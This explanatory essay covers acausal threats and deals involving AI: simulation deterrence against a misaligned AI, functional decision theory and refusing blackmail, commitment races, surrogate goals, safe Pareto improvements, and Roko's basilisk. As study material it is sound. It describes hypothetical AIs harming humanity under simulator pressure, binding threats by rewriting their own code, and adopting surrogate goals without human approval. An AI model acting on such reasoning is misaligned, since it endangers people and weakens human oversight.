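Suppose a rival makes 99 copies of an AI and writes its demand in the sky above each of them. An AI that sees the writing knows it is a copy. If it obeys, it gives up only simulated territory, which is worth nothing to the rival. An AI that sees an empty sky knows it is not one of these copies, and it has received no demand.

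The rival can make the original think it might be a copy only by giving the copies exactly the evidence that the original has. The original has received no message, so the copies can't receive one either, and all 100 have to guess the demand from what they know about the world. An AI that receives a message from its simulators may still have good reason to obey, but it is facing an ordinary threat or offer from someone with power over it.

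Humans have an advantage over distant rivals because they can leave messages for an AI in base reality, while a superintelligence in another universe can't add a page to that AI's internet. Nelson and Matolcsi published their proposals before any AI had taken over, so both the AI and its simulated copies can read them, and the copies don't need a special message. But humans can publish threats as easily as offers, and Nelson's message to the SL4 mailing list included a promise to shut down an AI that disobeyed.

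Some demands may be easy to guess without a message. An AI that expects to meet a rival in its own universe can assume that the rival will want territory. It would have much more trouble guessing whether a superintelligence in another universe wanted obelisks or corkscrews.

### Threateners with opposed demands

The many-gods objection applies to threats as well as rewards. If one simulator threatens to punish an AI for harming humans and another threatens to punish it for sparing them, the AI can't satisfy both. The formula for simulation deterrence covers this case, because *r* is positive for the first simulator and negative for the second.

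Threats can also conflict without being direct opposites. Suppose an AI has one planet to spare and thinks there is a 3 percent chance that a rival will punish it unless it covers the planet with obelisks. It thinks there is also a 3 percent chance of a second rival, which wants either corkscrews on that planet or no obelisks anywhere. Each punishment would be as bad for the AI as losing 100 planets.

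| What the second rival demands | Expected loss if the AI refuses both demands for its planet | Expected loss if it builds obelisks |
|---|---|---|
| Corkscrews on the same planet | 3 + 3 = 6 planets | 1 + 3 = 4 planets |
| No obelisks | 3 planets | 1 + 3 = 4 planets |

If the second rival wants corkscrews, the AI still reduces its expected loss by building obelisks, because it avoids one of the two punishments. If the second rival forbids obelisks, the two threats cancel out and the AI does better by keeping its planet. Threats with different demands therefore weaken each other less than threats with directly opposed demands.

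With enough competing threateners, however, giving in to any one of them achieves little. If the same 6 percent chance of punishment is spread over 60 rivals that all want different things, refusing them all has an expected loss of 6 planets. Obeying one rival reduces this by 0.1 planets but means giving up a whole planet, so the AI should refuse. Baumann considers a "threat auction", in which several extortionists try to outbid one another with larger threats against the same target. He tentatively thinks these auctions would not work well, because with more threats the target loses more by giving in, and a general policy of refusing becomes more attractive. But he warns that a target can't give in to everyone, so some of the extortionists may carry out their threats.

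The objection is much weaker if the threateners want the same thing. If all 60 rivals wanted the AI to stop building weapons, and stopping meant losing one planet, the AI could avoid the whole expected loss of 6 planets with that single concession.

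## The case for refusing to yield to threats

An AI could avoid choosing between opposed threats by refusing all of them. A target that is sure to refuse may face few threats in the first place, so this policy may be less harmful to the AI than it looks. Suppose a threatener demands 4 planets from an AI and will inflict a loss worth 10 if it doesn't get them. Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off by 1.

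| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target yields | −4 | +4 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −10 | −1 |

The last row assumes that the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat.

Once a threat has been made, a target that considers only the consequences from then on will yield, since losing 4 is better than losing 10. A threatener that predicts this will make the threat and gain 4. If it predicts a refusal, it expects to lose 1 by threatening, so it makes no threat and the target loses nothing.

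The target can deter this threat without being certain to refuse. By the same calculation as for Alice's threat to Bob, the threat is worth making only if the chance that the target yields is above one fifth. A target that refuses nine times in ten is therefore safe from this threat, provided the threatener knows how often it refuses.

### Functional decision theory and blackmail

The best-known argument for refusing comes from functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. Someone who predicts her accurately computes the same function, much as two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. So when she imagines choosing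 differently, she should imagine that the prediction was different too.

In one of their examples, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

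Causal and evidential reasoners both pay. By the time they receive the blackmailer's letter, the program is already running, and they can either pay and lose $1,000 or refuse and lose $1,000,000. Both would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. A functional reasoner doesn't need one. She compares a world in which her decision function pays, where the blackmailer almost certainly runs the program and she loses $1,000, with a world in which it refuses, where the blackmailer almost certainly leaves her alone. She would therefore refuse even after receiving the letter.

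*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) had described a similar case with an AI as the victim. The AI has made a fortune on the stock market, and a researcher who has its source code can predict what it will do. He also has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. The AI can stop the virus only by sending him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay. An AI that reasons causally would pay, so the researcher releases the virus. He wouldn't release it if the AI were going to refuse.

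Real threateners make mistakes, and some will threaten a target that was always going to refuse. In the game with planets, let *t* be the chance that someone threatens a target that yields, and *e* the chance that someone threatens a target that refuses. Yielding loses 4*t* on average and refusing loses 10*e*, so refusing is better when *e* is less than 40 percent of *t*, which means it prevents more than 60 percent of the threats that a yielding target would face. For a demand *D* and a threatened loss *L*, refusing is better when it prevents more than a fraction 1 − *D*/*L* of those threats.

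| Threat | Demand | Threatened loss | Share of threats that refusing must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market virus | $100 million | $150 million | 33.3% |
| The game above | 4 planets | 10 planets | 60% |
| Incriminating program | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this limit. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of the people who would refuse, refusing loses $900 on average, which is still better than paying $1,000. If the error rate is above 0.1 percent, a functional reasoner pays. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as an error rate at which a functional reasoner would pay, but refusing would then lose only $110 on average, so this is probably a slip for 0.11 percent.) The hardest threats to refuse are therefore those in which the demand is small and the threatened loss is large. A simulator that demanded one planet and threatened a loss worth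 a thousand planets would be in the same position as the blackmailer with the program.

A predictor can also take an evidential reasoner's money without threatening anything. In another example from Soares and Fallenstein, an AI thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. He asks the AI for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. He explains this rule when he asks. To an evidential reasoner, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so it pays. It loses $100.2 million on average, while an AI that refuses loses only $0.6 million, the expected loss from the scandal. Causal and functional reasoners both refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

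### Threats from humans

Soares used this reasoning against human threats to an AI in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He imagines an opponent who wants to build an AI that cares only about its own sensory rewards. The opponent's threat is that if the AI betrays humanity, the humans who survive in a few lucky futures will run a vast number of copies of it and give each one zero reward. The opponent argues that the AI should then expect to be one of those copies, and so behave.

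Soares calls this a threat, because the humans would be hurting the AI, and leaving themselves worse off, to change what it does. He thinks the AI would compare a policy of giving in to threats with a policy of refusing. If it gives in, people will threaten it, and its copies will get about half the maximum reward on average. If it refuses, there will very likely be only one of it, and it will get the full reward, since nobody gains by making the copies.

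The opponent insists that humans would make the copies anyway. Soares replies that, to influence the AI, humans would have to be willing to punish it even when they know that punishment achieves nothing. People who defend the threat because it might work are admitting that they would drop it if it couldn't. Humans would also have to understand the AI well enough to tell whether it gives in to threats, which Soares doubts they could do. He presents all this as a strong guess about the agents an AI is likely to meet, because an AI facing a different mix of agents might do better by giving in.

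The argument works only if threateners respond to incentives and predict the target's response before they do any harm. Refusing doesn't stop a threatener that would carry out its threat regardless of the target's policy. A simulator can make its prediction first with fairly little computation. If it plans to punish a million copies, it could run one, see that the copy refuses, and not run the rest.

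### Whether refusing is rational

Critics of functional decision theory mostly agree that it is useful to be someone who refuses blackmail, but they deny that this makes it rational to refuse once the blackmail has arrived. Schwarz, who refereed the functional decision theory paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. You are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse may rarely be blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed, and avoiding that "isn't on the table".

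He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Whether yielding or refusing does better depends on whether losses are counted from before or after the threat. In the game with planets, once the threat has been made, a target that yields loses 4 and one that refuses loses 10. If losses are counted from before the threat and the threatener predicts perfectly, the target that yields still loses 4, but the one that refuses loses nothing.

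William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, presses the same objection with a more extreme case. You must take one of two boxes. Taking the right box costs $100. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note explaining that she put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box. If your decision function chose that box, she would almost certainly have predicted it and put no bomb there, and you would have saved $100. MacAskill thinks any sensible theory must tell people to choose the best outcome when they know for certain what each choice will bring.

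Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, replied that a policy should be judged by the odds before anyone has read the note. By that standard, going left is a good bet because it saves $100 at a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, even though the person looking at the bomb has lost that bet. People have the same disagreement about blackmail, though most will find it easier to imagine refusing a blackmailer than taking the bomb.

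Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, roughly one where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness, and MacAskill thinks this leaves the claim weak. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to a different critic, defends the idea and argues that people would never apply this much scrutiny to any other way of making decisions. A simulator that punished AIs for having a refusal policy, whatever they did to humans, would pose an unfair problem in this sense, and an AI in its power would do better without the policy.

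For simulation deterrence, however, whether AIs will refuse threats matters more than whether refusing is right. The critics describe other ways to get an agent that refuses. MacAskill suggests assessing acts and dispositions separately, so that paying a blackmailer can be the right act even though the best disposition is to refuse. Schwarz suggests giving a causal reasoner some pride. In the game, a target that valued spiting the threatener at more than 6 would prefer to refuse, since −10 plus anything above 6 is better than −4. A threatener that predicted this would leave the target alone, as it would a functional reasoner.

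A causal reasoner might also commit to refusing, but only threateners that its commitment can still affect. If a simulator in another universe has already made its prediction, a causal reasoner sees nothing to gain by committing now. A functional reasoner would refuse that simulator too, because it treats the prediction as depending on its own decision function.

That dependence is the least developed part of the theory. Nobody has worked out how to calculate what would happen if a mathematical function gave an answer that it doesn't give, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this an open problem. Levinstein and Soares later defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), but the theory still relies on the same kind of dependence. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm. He also points out that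 a predictor may know nothing about how an agent thinks, only that Scottish people tend to choose one way and English people another.

This could leave an AI exposed to a simulator that relies on statistics. Suppose a rival has surveyed many civilizations and found that 70 percent of paperclip maximizers give in to threats. In the game above, it needs only 20 percent to give in, so it threatens all of them. A single AI that refused would hardly change the survey and would lose 10. Refusing would help only if enough paperclip maximizers reasoned so similarly that they would all make the same choice. A simulator with an accurate copy of the AI is easier to deter, since it can see that this particular AI refuses.

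### Which simulators are left

A refusal policy could also shorten the list of simulators an AI has to consider, though Soares was arguing about threats from humans and does not draw this inference. An AI that refuses threats but accepts offers could ignore every simulator that would punish it only to influence what AIs do. It would still have to consider simulators that offer rewards, whether they wanted humans spared or harmed.

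In the two cases below, every reward is worth 10 planets to the AI, every punishment is as bad as losing 10, and sparing humans in base reality means giving up 1 planet.

| | Effect of sparing humans | Probability, case A | Probability, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly simulator, rewards sparing | +10 | 10% | 5% |
| Friendly simulator, punishes harming | +10 | 20% | 30% |
| Hostile simulator, rewards harming | −10 | 5% | 5% |
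| Hostile simulator, punishes sparing | −10 | 30% | 20% |
| Base reality | −1 | 35% | 40% |
| **Expected gain from sparing, counting threats** | | **−0.85** | **+0.6** |
| **Expected gain from sparing, ignoring threats** | | **+0.15** | **−0.4** |

In case A, the refusal policy saves humanity, because most of the pressure to harm humans came from threats that the AI now ignores. In case B, the policy dooms humanity, because friendly simulators were relying mainly on threats of punishment. Both results would be the same if the punishing simulators predicted the refusal and never ran their simulations. The AI's other probabilities would then all rise by the same factor, so the better choice would stay the same.

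Refusal therefore doesn't answer the many-gods objection. The AI can ignore simulators that make threats, whether friendly or hostile, but it still has to compare the friendly simulators that offer rewards with the hostile ones that do. Refusal does change which simulators have influence. In the game, a threatener gives up 1 to inflict a loss of 10, and gives up nothing if the target yields, whereas a simulator that offers 10 planets has to hand over 10 planets every time an AI accepts. If AIs ignore threats, a simulator can no longer make up for having few resources by threatening severe harm. That should help humanity's descendants if Matolcsi is right that they would be hard to outbid.

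In return, humans would lose the use of punishment. Nelson's 2007 threat to shut down a copy of a rogue AI before it could finish its calculation would no longer deter anything, though Matolcsi's offer of 10 planets would still work. The loss may be small against a paperclip maximizer, which doesn't care what happens to its copies, but it would be greater against an AI that cared about its own survival or experiences.

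The AI can't ignore every simulator that might shut it down, though, because some would do so to protect conscious people in the simulation, whatever its policy on threats. If these simulators made up a third of the friendly punishers in case B, they would raise the expected gain from mercy by 1 planet, from −0.4 to +0.6, so the AI would spare humans. Hostile simulators could have their own reasons to destroy merciful AIs, but such reasons are harder to think of.

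### Refusing an unfair offer

An AI that refuses threats might also refuse offers it considers unfair. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers $1. This isn't a threat, since the responder would have had nothing without the proposer. If she considers only what happens after the offer, she takes the dollar. But if the proposer can predict that she will reject anything below $5, he does best to offer her $5.

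The reasoning for refusing unfair offers is the same as for refusing threats, but it is riskier to rely on. When a target always refuses threats and the threatener knows it, no threat is made and nobody loses anything. But if two people are splitting $10, and the proposer won't offer more than $1 while the responder won't take less than $5, both get nothing. Each can defend their policy on the grounds that it would do well against someone more flexible. To avoid the loss, they need compatible ideas of what is fair, which an AI and its simulators may not have.

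This could matter for Matolcsi's scheme. Suppose humanity's descendants would give up as many as 101 planets to save the Earth, and the AI would give up 1 planet by sparing it, with both figures already adjusted for each side's chance of winning. That leaves a gain of 100 planets to divide. An AI that accepted any profitable offer would spare humans for 10 planets. One that insisted on half the gain would want 51, and might take the Earth if it expected only 10, even though accepting would have left it 9 planets better off. Descendants who won could give 51 and still benefit, but they would have to know that the AI wanted that many.

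The winners also need to decide which of an AI's demands to refuse. If an AI would turn the Earth into paperclips whether or not anyone paid it to stop, paying it is an ordinary trade. If the AI has no use for the Earth and would destroy it only because humans elsewhere will pay to prevent this, it is threatening them. Paying in the second case would give AIs a reason to endanger planets they would otherwise have left alone.

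## Where refusing goes wrong, and proposals to limit the damage

A refusal policy protects an AI only from threateners that take the policy into account. In the refusal game, a threatener demands 4 planets and can inflict a loss worth 10 while losing 1 itself. Suppose a share *f* of threateners threaten everyone and always follow through if the target refuses. The rest threaten only targets they expect to yield.

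A target that always yields loses 4. One that always refuses loses 10*f* on average, because only the unresponsive threateners still threaten it, so refusing is better only when *f* is below 0.4. The table adds a target that can identify unresponsive threateners and yields only to them.

| Share of unresponsive threateners | Loss if the target always yields | Loss if it always refuses | Loss if it yields only to the unresponsive |
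|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 2.8 |

The last column looks best in every row, but it gives every other threatener a reason to become unresponsive too, since each would then get 4 planets from a target that would otherwise have given up nothing. If they all did, the target would lose 4 planets every time, just as it would with no refusal policy.

A threatener might be unresponsive out of spite. If it values the target's misfortune at more than the 1 planet it has to give up, it gains even when the target refuses. Another threatener might mistake an AI that refuses for one that yields, or might have committed itself before considering what the target would do.

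Commitments of this last kind are a problem even for agents that predict each other perfectly. Baumann argues in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that the threatener could commit to following through, and the target, foreseeing this, would give in. He considers this just as plausible as the target refusing and the threatener, foreseeing that, giving up. He sees no obvious solution. He also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can make commitments that the better predictor will foresee and have to work around.

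A target could try to discourage threats by preparing to retaliate. In Baumann's example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she carries out her threat. Following through would then cost her $2,500 instead of $500, so the threat is worth making only if she thinks he is more than 71 percent likely to pay, up from 33 percent. This protects Bob if Alice is unsure whether he will pay. But if she follows through anyway, refusing loses him $11,000 instead of $10,000. An AI would also find it hard to retaliate against a simulator in another universe, unless the simulator cared about something the AI could affect.

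### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) explains why agents might commit themselves too early. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will bully anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it cares enough about its reputation. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can control what the other does. For example, in the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws out her steering wheel first wins because the other has to swerve, but if both do it at about the same time, they crash.

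The refusal game can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the target has made no commitment and will yield. By committing to the threat, it expects to gain 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1, or 2.5 planets. The target thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the threatener has already committed. By committing to refuse, it expects to lose 0.3 × 10, or 3 planets, which is better than losing 4 by yielding. Both commit, the threatener carries out its threat, and the target loses 10 planets while the threatener loses 1.

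Either agent could have checked what the other had done before committing. But an agent that checks first may have to give way to whatever it finds, and a rival that knows this has more reason to commit. Which agent counts as first depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on clock time, so the race can happen between agents in different universes. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. A refusal policy that an AI adopts before it has thought much about other agents could itself be a hasty commitment.

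This can happen even when neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to resist and punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

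The two standards can differ considerably. Suppose there are 100 planets to divide. Agent A values every planet equally, while agent B has no use for more than 50.

| Standard of fairness | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If B insists on the Nash share and A on the Kalai-Smorodinsky share, they demand a total of 116.7 planets, though each believes it is asking only for what is fair.

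To the objection that AIs would be too clever to fall into this trap, Kokotajlo answers that they have an incentive to commit before they become clever, when they may still understand little about other agents. To the objection that ruinous threats are fairly rare in human society, he replies that an AI can bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code, and that some AIs may be harder to punish than any human bully. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough that they deserve much more work.

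### Giving way by degrees

Some of Kokotajlo's readers thought a sensible agent could remove the advantage of committing first. Suppose two people have $10 to split. One thinks $5 each is fair, but the other has committed to demanding $6. If the first person accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the demand brings in slightly less than $5 on average. Demanding $6 is then no better than asking for a fair share, and they still make a deal about five times in six.

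The same method helps a little in the refusal game. A threat is worth making only if its chance of success is above one fifth, so a target that yields slightly less often than that still deters responsive threateners. Against an unresponsive threatener, the target loses about 8.8 planets (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10) instead of 10. This raises the threshold for *f* from 40 percent to about 45 percent.

However, the method removes the incentive to commit only if agents know about it before they commit. Someone who committed to demanding $6 because he expected the other person to give in can't back out when he meets someone firmer. The method also requires a view about what is fair, which is what Kokotajlo's two AIs disagreed about.

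Agents could also keep their commitments open to revision. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of something. If verification takes time, both may lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the two turned out to be incompatible. But DiGiovanni points out that each might expect the other to exploit this promise by demanding more, and so might prefer a commitment it could not revoke.

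A waiting period before any commitment became binding would give the parties time to notice that their commitments conflict. They would still need some way to enforce the waiting period, and an AI and a simulator that can't communicate have none. An AI acting alone could settle on a good way to bargain before thinking in detail about what its rivals might have committed to. It can't be intimidated by a rival's commitment that it hasn't worked out, though a rival that had already committed might still carry out its threat.

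### Surrogate goals

A target that can't prevent every threat may still be able to ensure that threats do little harm when someone carries them out. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it a surrogate goal in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. The post suggests that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to its existing ones, in the hope that threateners will target this "honeypot" instead.

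Suppose a paperclip maximizer changes itself so that it also hates platinum spheres exactly 42.82 centimeters across, which nobody has any other reason to make. It sets the strength of this hatred so that a threatener could upset it as much by using 0.9 planets' worth of resources to make spheres as by destroying 10 planets. Destroying the 10 planets would take 1 planet's worth of resources, so making the spheres would take slightly less.

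| Outcome | Planets the AI loses | How bad this is by the AI's new goals | Threatener's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI yields | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The AI refuses and the threatener destroys planets | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| The AI refuses and the threatener makes spheres | 0 | 10 | −0.9 |

If the AI yields to half of all threats, a threatener gains 1.5 planets on average by threatening the AI's planets and 1.55 by threatening to make spheres, so it chooses spheres. The AI's average loss falls from 7 planets to 2, even though it gives in as often as before. Similarly, a distant rival that would have harmed copies of the AI might make spheres instead.

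The AI has to take the spheres as seriously as its planets. If it never yielded to threats about spheres, threateners would go back to threatening planets. DiGiovanni notes that the AI doesn't strictly need to change its goals for this. It could adopt a policy of yielding to harmless threats as often as it would to equally credible harmful ones, provided threateners could rely on that policy.

A surrogate goal helps when the AI refuses to give in to a threat. It is meant to leave the AI's concessions unchanged, so it does not help with the many-gods objection. An AI that would have harmed humans under threat from a hostile simulator will still do so.

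Even then, some unresponsive threateners may ignore the honeypot. A threatener that mistakenly expected the AI to yield would probably have chosen to threaten spheres, so its mistake does little damage. But a spiteful threatener may want to frustrate the AI's original goals, and one that committed to destroying planets before it learned about the spheres will still destroy planets.

Threateners and targets often have private information, which creates a further difficulty. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains that they usually don't know exactly how attractive a threat against the surrogate goal is compared with one against the original goal. If a threatener is short of platinum and would have to spend 1.2 planets on spheres, it will threaten the AI's planets instead. The AI can guard against this by choosing a surrogate that takes far fewer resources to threaten,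 but a threatener with less to lose can demand more.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this as a negotiation. Let *T* be the target's loss if the threatener follows through, *C* the threatener's own loss, and α the threat's credibility, from 0 to 1. If the target pays *R* to avoid the threat, the Nash bargaining solution chooses the *R* that maximizes

(α*T* − *R*)(α*C* + *R*)

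Setting the derivative to zero gives *R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2. With a fully credible threat and a *T* of 10, the AI gives up 4.5 planets if *C* is 1, 4.55 if it is 0.9, and 5 if making spheres takes no resources. So in this model, even a surrogate that takes no resources to threaten makes the AI give up only half a planet more than when *C* is 1, which is a small sacrifice for avoiding a possible loss of 10.

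### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea into a more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off whatever strategies they started with. In symbols, let *p* be a list of everyone's strategies, *g* the change, and *u*ᵢ the payoff to agent *i*. Then *g* is safe for a set of possible strategies if, for every agent and every *p* in the set,

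*u*ᵢ(*g*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*)

The agents can benefit without agreeing on a fair division. They can make the same demands as before but arrange to do less damage if those demands conflict. For example, they could agree to abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

Anthony DiGiovanni has worked on a version called renegotiation. In an example from his agenda, two AIs are deciding whose values to give a successor. One demands a 50 percent share. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but each adds that if the other is also willing to renegotiate, they will fall back on a struggle for power without the doomsday device.

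An agent may not want to renegotiate even when doing so would leave everyone better off. It may worry that its willingness to renegotiate will encourage others to demand more, whether or not they renegotiate themselves. The two sides may also insist on different fallbacks, which would bring back the original dispute. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which agents avoid these problems and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded.

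In the refusal game, a suitable fallback would be for the AI to lose 4 planets and the threatener to gain nothing. Both would prefer this to a conflict in which the AI loses 10 planets and the threatener loses 1. The threatener would have no reason to provoke a conflict, since the fallback would leave it no better off than if it had never made the threat. If every unresponsive threatener accepted the fallback, refusing would lose the AI 4*f* planets on average instead of 10*f*. Always yielding would lose it 4, so refusing would be better unless every threatener was unresponsive, and the threshold of 0.4 would disappear.

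This result depends on several assumptions, including that agents commit independently of one another and that each can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. DiGiovanni's agenda lists these two among the assumptions he hopes to relax. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that agents can verify afterwards. This is easier for two AIs that meet, but an AI in base reality can't observe a distant simulator even afterwards.

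An agent that expects a safe fallback may also demand more, much as people with insurance may take more risks. DiGiovanni considers an agent that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side uses the fallback, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't. The fallback has raised its demand, so it is more likely to come into conflict with anyone who refuses to use one. For this reason, a surrogate goal may work only if the AI adopts it before making other commitments, so that it already wants to avoid the spheres when it decides how hard to bargain.

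DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help, but that the AIs or their developers could accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change the AI's values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a human.

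### Whether humans should commit to acausal deals

Early commitment is also dangerous for people who promise to simulate and reward AIs. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, advises against making such commitments strongly because acausal trade may be dangerous. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself. He also worries that an aligned AI could get into fights with other value systems across the multiverse, and that people would then wish they had built a paperclip maximizer instead.

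Wei Dai doubts that people's later selves will keep vows they no longer agree with. If he is right, people may be unable to make strong promises, which would make such promises less useful to Matolcsi but also less dangerous. The risk that concerns Shlegeris would be greater once people could write their promises into an AI that could not reconsider them.

Matolcsi's own promise was conditional. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he said he was willing to put a lot of his resources into the simulations if he lived to see a good future, and he encouraged others to do the same. But he asked readers to tell him if the plan was wrongheaded, and promised to announce within two weeks whether he had found a significant hole in it or was still committed.

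A promise may not need to be very firm to have an effect. In the earlier example, an updateless AI gained 20 planets for every 1 it gave up by showing mercy. That AI should still spare humans if it thinks the winners are more than 5 percent likely to keep their promise.

Matolcsi would also leave the reward open to revision. An AI might want to do something so terrible with its 10 planets that giving them to it would be an atrocity. He would promise such an AI an honest attempt to find a morally acceptable deal that it considered just as good. If he instead promised it 10 planets to use as it liked, his descendants would have to choose between breaking that promise and permitting the atrocity. He admits that some AIs might accept no morally acceptable substitute, and that such an AI might destroy the Earth because it expected to gain nothing by cooperating.

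Soares doubted that the winners would want to give up any of their resources. He guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so they would do better to keep them together. Matolcsi found this hard to reconcile with warnings that AI will very probably kill people's children. He thought anyone who gave such warnings but would not commit even a billionth of humanity's future resources to reducing the danger should say so openly.

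## Roko's basilisk: the argument and its failure

Some people have worried that acausal extortion could target humans as well as AIs. On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that an otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help create it. Anyone who foresaw the punishment would then help in order to avoid it. The argument fails, mainly because people can't predict such an AI well enough to give it a reason to punish them. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki page, LessWrong users generally rejected the argument at the time and seem to have grown more skeptical since.

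The name comes from a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because people supposedly put themselves at risk merely by hearing the argument.

Roko was criticizing Yudkowsky's proposal that a friendly AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", a procedure that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Roko thought such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about the risk of human extinction but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing it. He called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

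*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko wanted nobody to build an AI of this kind, although many later accounts describe his argument as an appeal for donations. When a commenter told him that threats of torture would bring Yudkowsky's research institute a mob with pitchforks rather than more money, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob.

The argument has six premises.

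### Premise 1: a future AI would torture people to be created sooner

Every day that a benevolent AI doesn't exist, people die whom it could have saved, so a utilitarian might accept a few victims if that made the AI exist sooner. Yudkowsky replied that torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values, so an AI that followed those values would not use them. This reply refutes Roko's own version of the argument, provided the AI has the values its makers intended.

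The objection that a benevolent AI would not torture people doesn't apply to a misaligned AI. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, replaces the benevolent AI with a superintelligence that simply wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. Such an AI would have no scruples about torture, but the argument's other five premises would still have to be true of it.

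### Premise 2: it could reach the people it wanted to punish

Many of the people threatened with punishment would be dead by the time the AI existed. To punish them, it would have to copy them from whatever records survived, and the threat would work only if people today feared for the copies as they fear for themselves. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a post on Freethought Blogs, describes that kind of selfishness on behalf of a future clone as baffling.

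A commenter added a dilemma for the benevolent AI. If it can recreate the dead accurately, it can save them no matter how late it is built, so it has no reason to pressure people to build it sooner. If it can't, any copy it tortures is a different person from the one it meant to punish.

These replies only lower the probability. Some people do identify with their copies, or wonder whether they already are copies. The AI could punish anyone still alive without copying them, and the dilemma doesn't apply to an AI that has no interest in saving people.

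### Premise 3: it would have a reason to carry out the punishment

Once the AI exists, people have either helped to create it or not. Punishing those who didn't would use up resources and couldn't change the past, so an AI that reasons causally would punish nobody. In 2014, Yudkowsky considered this the most obvious obstacle to the argument but not a decisive one, because some decision theories allow an agent to keep commitments for acausal reasons.

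The Alignment Forum page explains how this might work with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob but knows his source code exactly. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Bob reasons causally, Alice can see from his code that he won't bother to punish her. But if he uses timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory, he could regard his decision and her prediction of it as linked, and punish her if she doesn't pay.

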